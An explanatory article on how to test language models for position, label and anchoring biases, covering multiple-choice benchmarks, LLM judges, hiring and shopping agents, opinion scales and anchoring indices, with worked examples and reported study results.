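The basic test always labels the first option A and the last option D, so it can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. In *PageRecall* (2026), which tests a system for answering questions about research papers, the system chose A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22 over 50 questions. It could have been favouring the letter D or the last place in the list.

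To tell them apart, a tester has to move the letters and the contents independently. A question with two options, the simplest case, needs four versions. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Correct option has label A | Correct option has label B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option is first | 86% | 80% |
| Correct option is second | 78% | 72% |

Averaging across each row gives 83% for first place and 75% for second, a position effect of 8 points. Averaging down each column gives 82% for A and 76% for B, a label effect of 6 points. The basic test uses only the versions with A first and B second, so it finds a gap of 86 − 72 = 14 points, the sum of both effects. If the model instead favoured the letter B by 8 points, the two effects would cancel and the basic test would find no gap.

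For longer lists, *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a design that takes less computation. It compares the original list with three rearrangements, shown here for a question about the capital of Australia.

| Place | Original | Letters reversed | Whole lines reversed | Contents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A. Canberra | D. Canberra | D. Perth | A. Perth |
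| Second | B. Sydney | C. Sydney | C. Melbourne | B. Melbourne |
| Third | C. Melbourne | B. Melbourne | B. Sydney | C. Sydney |
| Fourth | D. Perth | A. Perth | A. Canberra | D. Canberra |

A model that always picks the letter A changes its answer from Canberra to Perth when only the letters are reversed, but not when whole lines are reversed. A model that always picks the first line does the opposite. An ordinary reordering reverses only the contents, which changes both models' answers, so it can't distinguish between them.

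The drawback of lettering the options from D to A is that the unusual order may itself affect the model's answer. Removing the letters avoids this and leaves only position bias, but the model then has to write out its choice, which is a different task.

### What the early studies found

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They reported that accuracy varied by roughly 13 to 75 points depending on the order of the answer options. Even on logic puzzles where GPT-4 scored 92.3%, the gap was 13.1 points.

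These figures aren't comparable with the 11-point gap in the worked example. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used the correct answers to find the most helpful and most harmful order for each question, then compared accuracy under the two. The resulting gap reflects guessing as well as bias. Suppose a model has no preference for any position, but on a fifth of the questions it guesses at random each time it is asked. Across all 24 orders, it will get nearly every one of those questions right at least once and wrong at least once, so the gap will be about 20 points.

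Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order matters most when a model is uncertain between two or three options. Ok and colleagues later found good evidence for the uncertainty part of this explanation. They measured the difference between the probabilities of the model's two leading options, and it was usually smaller for questions whose answer changed when the options were reordered. If one picks one of these questions and one stable question at random, the stable question has the larger difference about 85% of the time.

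In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models by moving every correct answer to the same position. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the normal answer key, 68.2% when every correct answer was at A, and 41.2% when every one was at D. With all the correct answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5-turbo, which had been 14 points ahead on the normal key.

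Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause was label bias. They measured how much GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy varied depending on whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D. The standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, and only 1.0 when they removed them. But several other models, including LLaMA-30B, still had a pronounced position bias without letters.

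Wei and colleagues came to a different conclusion the following year. They tested three strong models of the time, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, on six benchmarks. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, reversing whole lines changed more answers than reversing the letters. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its answers when the lines were reversed and 24.2% when the letters were. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern. On a benchmark with two options per question, the 7B version changed its answer every time the contents swapped places, as it would if it always picked the same slot.

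Both teams could be right, because they measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, while Zheng and colleagues measured a consistent bias towards certain letters. Reordering the lines may change many answers in no particular direction, while the letters may cause a smaller but more consistent bias. The two teams also used different versions of GPT-3.5-turbo.

The balance between position bias and label bias seems to vary with the model and the material. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that on legal questions the bias was "positional first and token-dependent second", where the tokens are the option labels. A tester who needs to know the cause has to measure it for the model being tested.

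The measured order effect also depends on how the tester reads the answer. Many early experiments used only the probabilities of the first token, such as A or B. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the answer obtained this way with the one the model wrote out in full. When the two disagreed, the written answer was less sensitive to order.

### Results for recent models

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a much broader test. They asked each of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions with the correct answer in each of the four positions, for about 56,000 prompts per run. The option letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the results combine position bias and label bias. The temperature was 0, and the models in the tables below did no extended reasoning of their own.

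They used four kinds of prompt. The model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and the prompt contained either no worked examples or five. These are the gaps in points for English:

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
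| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The table only loosely supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B on both direct prompts, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than its predecessor when given no examples.

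The prompt made at least as much difference. Without worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models. Adding five examples to the direct prompt greatly widened the gap for Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3.2 but more than halved it for Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if their correct answers favour some letters. A published gap therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

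The researchers also tested four other languages, with 1,425 questions in each. These gaps come from the step-by-step prompt without examples:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
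| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B did well in Chinese but had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in every language, so a good result in English is a poor guide to results in other languages. Li and colleagues give no error bars. Differences of 2 or 3 points may be noise, but a gap of 20 points on this many questions is far too large to be noise.

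Turning on extended reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across the four positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even, and it fell slightly with reasoning on. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are nearly immune to position bias from only these two models, both from the same developer, but Ku's letter counts for eight reasoning models support the same conclusion.

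Reasoning may reduce order effects on questions with a correct answer because the model can work out the answer before it picks a letter. It may not protect against anchoring or framing, or against order effects when there is no correct answer. On economic choices without a correct answer, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning increased position bias in three of four small models and reversed its direction in the fourth.

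The same test works for documents. Li and colleagues gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions. In English, the gap between positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and between 2.1 and 3.5 for the other models. Most models did best when the answer document was near the beginning or end. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally did best when the correct answer came first.

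Ok and colleagues tested three newer OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions, asking for one-letter replies. They also asked each question twice with the answer options in the same order, to see how often the answer changed anyway.

| Model | Answer changed, same order | Answer changed, different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

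Of the three models, only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers more often after reordering than expected by chance. Its flip rate across four orders was 34.2%, which would look like severe order sensitivity if the researchers had not also repeated questions to measure chance variation. None of the models had a detectable preference for particular answer letters.

### Corrections and what they hide

The most direct correction is to ask each question in several orders and combine the answers. Using four cyclic shifts requires four times as many queries. *PageRecall* used three orders and a majority vote, which raised accuracy on its development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed.

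Taking a vote over a model's answers to the same question in several option orders always produces a single answer, so the vote's flip rate across those orders is zero however unstable the model is. The score after voting therefore describes the model plus the voting procedure. Someone who asks the model once, in one order, still gets the uncorrected behaviour.

A version that takes less compute is to ask each question with its options in one order and then in reverse, and multiply the two probabilities for each option. With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C, which cancels out a steady preference for early letters but not a preference for A and D over B and C.

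Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, which estimates the model's preference for each letter and removes it. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to two separate factors:

P(letter) ∝ prior for the letter × probability of the option's content

PriDe estimates the prior from about 5% of the questions, each presented in all four cyclic orders. For each question, it averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over those orders. Every option appears once beside every letter, so the contents contribute equally to each average and any remaining difference comes from the letters. PriDe then averages the priors over these questions and divides the probabilities on all the other questions by that average.

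Suppose the prior is 40% for A and 20% each for B, C and D, and the model gives A 45%, B 35%, and C and D 10% each. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.125, 1.75, 0.5 and 0.5. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 29%, 45%, 13% and 13%, so the answer changes from A to B.

PriDe averages about 1.15 calls per question, with four calls for 5% of the questions and one for each of the rest, provided the model's token probabilities are available. GPT-3.5-turbo didn't provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers. The method also can't separate label bias from position bias, and it applies the same correction to every question, even if the model's preference varies from question to question.

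Ok and colleagues compared these corrections on 41 models, using questions with four or ten options. The call counts below are calculated for four options, and the last two columns show changes from the uncorrected results.

| Correction | Calls per question | Gap (points) | Model pairs that swap rank | Accuracy (points) | Questions always wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
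| PriDe | 1.15 | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and its reverse | 2 | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe nearly halved the gap but left the flip rate almost unchanged. In 15.4% of model pairs, the order of the options still decided which model ranked higher. Combining an order with its reverse made answers more stable, but often the stable answer was the same wrong option every time. A tester who measured only stability would count those questions as improvements.

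In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) change the test instead of the model's answers. They first send the model 1,000 prompts with no meaningful content and record which slot it picks. They then place the correct answer in each slot with a probability inversely proportional to that slot's share of the picks, so it appears more often in the slots the model avoids. They also remove the labels and tend to place the most similar wrong option far from the correct one.

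SCOPE overcorrects. When correct answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that ignores the question scores 25%, whatever its preferences. SCOPE pushes that score lower. The model in the first worked example has a true mean of 75%. If it picked the first slot 40% of the time on meaningless prompts and each other slot 20%, SCOPE would put only one in seven correct answers in the first slot, and the model would score 74%. SCOPE also gives each model a different answer key, which makes comparisons between models less fair.

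The distortion can be much larger. Jeong and colleagues calculate that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked slots by preference alone, it would give the correct answer only 0.4% of the time. Nearly all the correct answers must therefore have been in slots it had rarely or never chosen on the meaningless prompts.

Some of the evidence for SCOPE is also doubtful. On MMLU, Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6% normally, 67.1% without labels and 64.6% with shuffled options, but 23.8% with both changes. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied on shortcuts. An error in matching the model's answers to the shuffled options seems more likely, since neither change alone lowered the score much. They also write that the number of consistently correct answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another benchmark rose from 96 to 104, but in their results table it rose from 337 to 398.

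Reordering the options cannot fix a question if models can pick out the correct option without reading the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* showed models the options from legal exams without the questions. Averaging over all four positions changed their accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so position had little to do with how they recognised the correct options.

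## Testing order effects when a model compares or recommends

Many questions people ask models have no answer key. A developer asks a model judge which of two chatbot replies is better, a recruiter asks which applicant to interview, and a survey researcher asks for an opinion. In these cases, a tester can't measure accuracy by position, but can check whether the model's answer changes when the options are reordered.

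### The swap test

The tester shows the model each pair twice, in separate conversations, once with A first and once with B first. Three figures summarise the results:

- The first-slot rate is the share of all verdicts that go to whichever answer came first. Without position bias it is 50%, because each answer comes first once.
- The flip rate, as in the multiple-choice tests, is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order.
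- The order-averaged win rate is the share of all verdicts that go to A.

Suppose a judge model compares answers from systems A and B to 100 questions, once in each order. It picks A 70 times when A is first and 40 times when A is second. B therefore wins 60 times when B is first, so the answer shown first wins 70 + 60 = 130 of the 200 comparisons, or 65%. A wins 70 + 40 = 110, an average win rate of 55%. A tester who ran only the comparisons with A first would have reported 70%.

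These totals don't determine how many verdicts flipped. A's wins fell by 30 between the two rounds, so at least 30 pairs flipped, but there could have been as many as 90. Here are two of the possible splits:

| Verdicts on a pair | Fewest flips | More flips |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 40 | 25 |
| B both times | 30 | 15 |
| First slot both times | 30 | 45 |
| Second slot both times | 0 | 15 |
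| Flip rate | 30% | 60% |

The first-slot rate depends only on the balance between the two kinds of flip:

first-slot rate = 50% + (share picking the first slot twice − share picking the second slot twice) / 2

Both columns give 50% + 30%/2 = 65%. A judge that chose at random would also have a first-slot rate of about 50%, but it would flip on half of all pairs. The tester therefore needs both the first-slot rate and the flip rate, and has to keep the verdicts for each pair.

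The two verdicts on a pair aren't independent, so margins of error should be calculated from 100 pairs rather than 200 verdicts. With the fewest flips, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 63% for A's win rate and from about 60% to 70% for the first-slot rate. These results show a clear position bias but not that A is better.

The tester should run one order twice to see how many flips are due to chance. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran this check on four small open models with 100 pairs. Repeating an order changed no verdicts, while swapping changed between 19 and 47. However, the models always chose their top-scoring token, so repeats were almost bound to agree. A large imbalance between flips that favor the first slot and flips that favor the second is better evidence of position bias, because random instability would produce similar numbers of each.

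### Position bias in model judges

Researchers noticed order effects as soon as they began using models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced a widely used set of questions for comparing chatbots, found that most judges favoured the first answer. Wang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* at about the same time. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), early studies found that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

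Newer judge models vary widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on MT-Bench and measured how far each one's rate of choosing one slot was from 50%. The distance was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. They had switched off built-in reasoning for seven models, including GPT-5.4, so those models might show less bias in normal use.

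Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge tested, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. A judge that always picked the first option would score a perfect 1, so measuring repeatability can't replace a swap test.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from 50% on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. In 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second, and in one it picked whichever came first.

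The layout of the prompt can reverse position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. They placed the article either before or after the two summaries. They also kept the summaries to similar lengths, because judges tend to prefer longer ones. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. The first-slot rates below are calculated from the paper's flip counts.

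| Judge | Flips, article before | First-slot rate, article before | Flips, article after | First-slot rate, article after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 75.6% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 46.7% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 51.9% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 56.7% | 23.7% | 49.5% |

In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from a strong preference for the first slot to a moderate one for the second. With the article after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot close to half the time, but nearly a quarter of its verdicts flipped when the summaries swapped places.

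### Why close pairs flip

Suppose a judge gives each answer a quality score and then adds one point to whichever came first. If A scores 8 and B scores 5 before the bonus, A wins in both orders. If B scores 7.5 instead, whichever answer comes first wins. The order changes the verdict only when the original scores are less than a point apart.

The flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge. If the quality gaps in a test set are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points, this judge flips on 10% of pairs. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 2 points, it flips on 50%, although its position bias is the same.

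Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for this in *Judging the Judges*. They tested 15 judges and found that verdicts became more consistent as the quality gap between answers grew. But part of this relationship is built into the method, because they calculated the gap from the same judges' verdicts and counted each flip as half a win for each side. If every pair involving a system flipped, its win rate would be 50% and its quality gap zero by definition.

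Independent measures of the quality gap give weaker support to the near-tie explanation. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) compared research papers, using their review scores to measure the gap, and found that larger gaps were weakly associated with more consistent verdicts. Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries in flipped pairs were barely more alike than those in stable pairs, with an average text similarity of 0.876 against 0.868. This is only weak evidence against the near-tie explanation, because nearly all their pairs were very similar, and two differently worded summaries can be equally good.

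A quality gap between two answers reduces order effects only if the judge can detect it. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will still treat the two as nearly tied. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, flipping less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

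The simplest way to control for near-ties is to compare judges only on the same pairs. Grouping the pairs by quality gap and reporting a flip rate for each group is more informative, as long as the gap isn't based on the judge's own verdicts. The tester can take the gap from human ratings or create it by damaging one copy of an answer by a known amount.

A test can also measure how large a gap between the options cancels the slot's advantage. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) does this for AI shopping agents, expressing the effect of a seller's cue as an equivalent difference in price. If an agent picks the first of two identical pairs of headphones until that pair costs 4% more than the second (an invented figure), the first slot is worth a 4% difference in price. This measure doesn't depend on how many near-ties the test set contains.

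### Choosing candidates and products

The shopping agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the seller's cue had little effect. As the paper points out, an agent that always picks the first product will choose each product exactly half the time if the tester balances the order. A 50% average may therefore look like indifference between the products when the agent is ignoring them.

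For longer lists, the tester puts the options in random order. Allouah and colleagues shuffled eight products in their mock store in each of 500 scenarios per product category. They also varied prices, ratings, review counts and tags such as "Sponsored" independently of position. No slot had better products on average, so an unbiased agent would choose each slot about 12.5% of the time.

Studies of hiring disagree about which position has the advantage. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions, and most favoured the candidate listed first. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found the opposite in four newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. They created stronger and weaker CVs by adding or removing specific qualifications, and all four models picked the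 stronger one more often when it came second. In lists of four, which they tested in all 24 orders, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

When the stronger résumé came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was more likely to win in that order, but their prompt allowed ties, which could partly explain why the rate was below half.

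In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a smaller effect in five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When the models ranked four applicants for a job, a loan or medical attention, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). These studies used different models and prompts, and the results for summaries suggest that the layout alone could explain a change of direction.

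Even a small order effect can distort an audit for discrimination. Vohra and Ravikiran found a position effect at least comparable to the largest effect they found for race. Labels can also distort an audit. When Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B", several models slightly favoured Candidate A. This could have been mistaken for a preference for men, but the difference disappeared when Rozado gave each label to men and women equally often.

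Forcing a model to choose between equal candidates makes order effects worse. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models pairs of résumés that were identical except that one omitted the section on interests and community activities. When the prompt allowed ties, seven models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. When it didn't, the models overwhelmingly chose the first résumé. The forced choices also produced an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against candidates who were compared with Anglo candidates. That ratio would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

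### Opinion questions

For a yes-or-no opinion, the tester can list the two answers in both orders and use the same three figures. For a rating scale, testers usually reverse the scale. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gives the example of asking how important religion is in the model's life, first with answers numbered from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), and then with the numbering reversed.

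If a model answers 2 on a four-point importance scale and 2 again when the scale is reversed, it has chosen "rather important" and then "not very important". The second answer converts to 5 − 2 = 3 on the original numbering, so the order effect is one step and the order-averaged answer is 2.5. Reversing a five-point scale leaves the neutral option third, so it can't reveal a bias toward the middle position.

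Order effects differ greatly between models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for half of its samples from the small model Phi-3-mini and found that answers shifted towards options later in the list by an average of about 0.20 on a normalised scale. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" moved the main aggregate result only from 0.570 to 0.584.

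Order effects also depend on the form of the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that recent models favoured the first-listed option by only 2.1 percentage points on average. In 82.7% of combinations of model and question, the answer was the same in all 33 attempts across both orders. But GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when restating its view in open text, and towards the last by 23.3 points when answering yes or no. A tester should therefore use the final application's question format, and should also compare the shift from reordering with the shift from harmless edits such as typos.

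### Weighing the remedies

Many evaluators count a flipped pair as a tie and give half a win to each side, which produces the same win rate as averaging both orders. In the example with 100 pairs, A gets 40 + 30/2 = 55 with the fewest flips and 25 + 60/2 = 55 with more flips. Discarding the flipped pairs instead gives A 40/70 = 57% in the first case and 25/40 = 62.5% in the second, and leaves only the pairs that were easy for the judge.

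Averaging over both orders stops either system from benefiting from its slot, but it can also understate real differences. Suppose A's answer is slightly better on every question, but on half of them the judge's preference for the first slot outweighs the difference. A then wins in both orders on half the questions and in only one order on the rest, so its averaged win rate is 75% instead of 100%. Judges with different amounts of position bias can produce different win rates for the same answers, even after averaging.

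Averaging is still the best basic method for comparing two systems over many questions. It is less useful for a single decision, such as which applicant to interview, because a flipped pair gives no verdict and somebody has to look more closely. Showing the model each pair only once, in random order, takes half as many model calls and is also fair on average, but it can't reveal flips.

Shaik and colleagues suggest a way to find pairs whose verdicts are likely to flip when the order is swapped, without judging every pair in both orders. They trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier gave a pair that would flip a higher risk score than a stable pair about 85% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did so only 62% of the time. The method requires access to the judge's internals, and the researchers haven't tested how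 many calls it would save.

Letting the judge declare a tie often makes order effects worse when used on its own. Zarei and colleagues offered this option and counted a tie in only one order as a disagreement. With the article before the summaries, GPT-5-mini picked the same slot twice on 12.8% of pairs with the tie option, down from 27.1% without it. But on another 26.4% it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one pair in that layout, yet its first-slot rate rose from 75.6% to 84.5%.

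Combining the tie option with a written analysis worked better. The judge analysed the summaries first, then compared them separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Total disagreement fell by 44–65% relative to the same four comparisons without ties or analysis. But that baseline was usually worse than asking only which summary was better. Compared with that single question, the combined method reduced disagreement in seven of eight combinations and increased it in one, from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The judges named the same winner in both orders on only 9–29% of comparisons and tied both times on 51–67%. A tester who allows ties should report how often the judge picks a winner.

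When a model scores each answer alone, there is no first or second position for it to favor. In Roy and colleagues' tests, scores from 0 to 100 also detected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. However, models use the scale differently. The cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

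Scoring answers one at a time also has order effects, because the prompt usually contains a list of criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings based on a fixed rubric order with rankings that balanced the order. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested, the top-ranked answer changed for 21–38% of prompts. Testers who use this method should still vary the order of the rubric.

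## Testing for anchoring

Showing that the model had no good reason to use the anchor is harder than computing an anchoring index, which takes one line of arithmetic.

### Computing the anchoring index

1. Choose quantities that the model knows only roughly. An anchor is unlikely to move a model that knows the exact answer, and a model that knows nothing may have only the anchor to go on.
2. Ask for each quantity without an anchor, at least 20 times in separate conversations, and record the median and the spread.
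3. Pick one anchor above that median and one below it.
4. Ask again after the high anchor and after the low anchor, changing nothing but the number.
5. Compute the anchoring index from the two median estimates.

Jacowitz and Kahneman took their anchors from the 15th and 85th percentiles of people's unanchored answers, and a tester can do the same with a model's. But if the model's answers vary little, the two anchors will be very close together, and each model will get different anchors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) instead multiplied and divided the true value by 1.5, so every model got the same anchors.

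For a true value of 300, that method gives anchors of 450 and 200. Suppose the model's median estimate is 300 without an anchor, 330 after the high one and 280 after the low one (invented figures). The index has a linear and a logarithmic form:

linear index = (330 − 280) / (450 − 200) = 50 / 250 = 0.20

log index = (ln 330 − ln 280) / (ln 450 − ln 200) = 0.164 / 0.811 = 0.20

Neither formula uses the unanchored estimate, but it shows how much each anchor contributed to the shift. Here the high anchor moved the estimate 30 of a possible 150 and the low anchor moved it 20 of a possible 100, so each had an effect of 0.20. Estimates of 350 and 300 would give the same linear index, but the low anchor would have had no effect.

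The two forms differ when the anchors are far apart. In the earlier Mississippi example, the linear index is 0.50, but the log index is 0.29. The high anchor is about 29 times the low one, while the estimates differ by a factor of only 2.6. The log form suits positive quantities that people misjudge by large factors, such as populations. It makes no sense for calendar years, and it fails for quantities that can be zero or negative. The tester should choose a form before seeing the results.

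The index can also be noisy. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 40, then 25 answers per version give a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.31 around the index of 0.20. If the anchors were half as far apart, the interval would be twice as wide.

### SynAnchors

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 anchoring questions, and tests 11 models on it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions. People then looked up the true values and removed questions whose answers the models already seemed to know.

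Sixty of the questions use a comparison. The model receives the question "How many fjords are there in Norway?", answers whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500, and then gives an estimate in the same conversation. The other 40 mention an irrelevant number. For example, a question about the weight of a pelican follows "The slot machine stopped on 114."

For the comparison questions, Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers after each anchor, dropped the top and bottom 15%, and computed the linear index. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4, the bottom of the 0.4–0.6 range that they give for people. These are the results for seven of the models:

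| Model | Mean index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

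Huang and colleagues conclude that most models are at least as anchored as people. Six of the 11 were, but only two had an index above 0.6. They also removed the minus sign from negative indices, so the averages measure the size of the bias and include shifts away from the anchor.

A bigger flaw in the score for the slot-machine questions is that its formula doesn't include the anchor's value. The score is the average absolute percentage difference between answers with and without the number. Suppose a model's answer is 5 kg half the time and 10 kg the other half, whatever the slot machine shows. Its average difference would be 37.5%, well above the 20% that Huang and colleagues require for anchoring. They also require a statistically significant difference, which would usually exclude this model from the percentages in the table. But a significant shift away from the anchor would still count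 as anchoring. Asking each question with both a high and a low slot-machine number, and computing a signed index, would solve this.

### When the anchor is information

The main objection to anchoring tests is that using the anchor may be sensible. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords has probably not picked 2,500 at random. The anchoring test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* has the same problem. A marketing manager who is asked about a budget, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?", could reasonably infer that a figure near 87% is normal or already under discussion. The question also has no correct answer, so nobody can show that moving towards 87% made the decision worse. Tversky and Kahneman made their anchor look random by spinning a wheel in front of their participants.

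A simple model shows how far a hint should move an estimate. Suppose someone combines their own guess with a number from another source, and the errors in both are independent and normally distributed. The best weight to put on the other number is:

weight = variance of own guess / (variance of own guess + variance of the source)

This weight is also the anchoring index, because the estimate moves by that fraction of any change in the number. The ideal index is 0.5 if the source is as reliable as the person's own guess, and 0 if the number is random. Experiments on people find an index of about 0.5, which can be a serious bias or exactly the right response, depending on where the number came from.

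Jhang's Experiment A tests this directly by giving the same number two different sources. It uses 50 questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. Each question appears without an anchor, with a high and a low number from a random-number generator, and with the same two numbers from a "reliable reference source". Jhang computes a log index for each source and subtracts one from the other:

source selectivity = index for the reliable source − index for the random generator

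Suppose the estimates of 330 and 280 in the earlier example followed random numbers, and that the model gave 420 and 220 when the same numbers came from the reliable source. The log index would be 0.80 for the reliable source and 0.20 for the random numbers, so the selectivity would be 0.60. The model would be distinguishing between the sources, but it would still have a bias of 0.20, because the random numbers should have had no effect.

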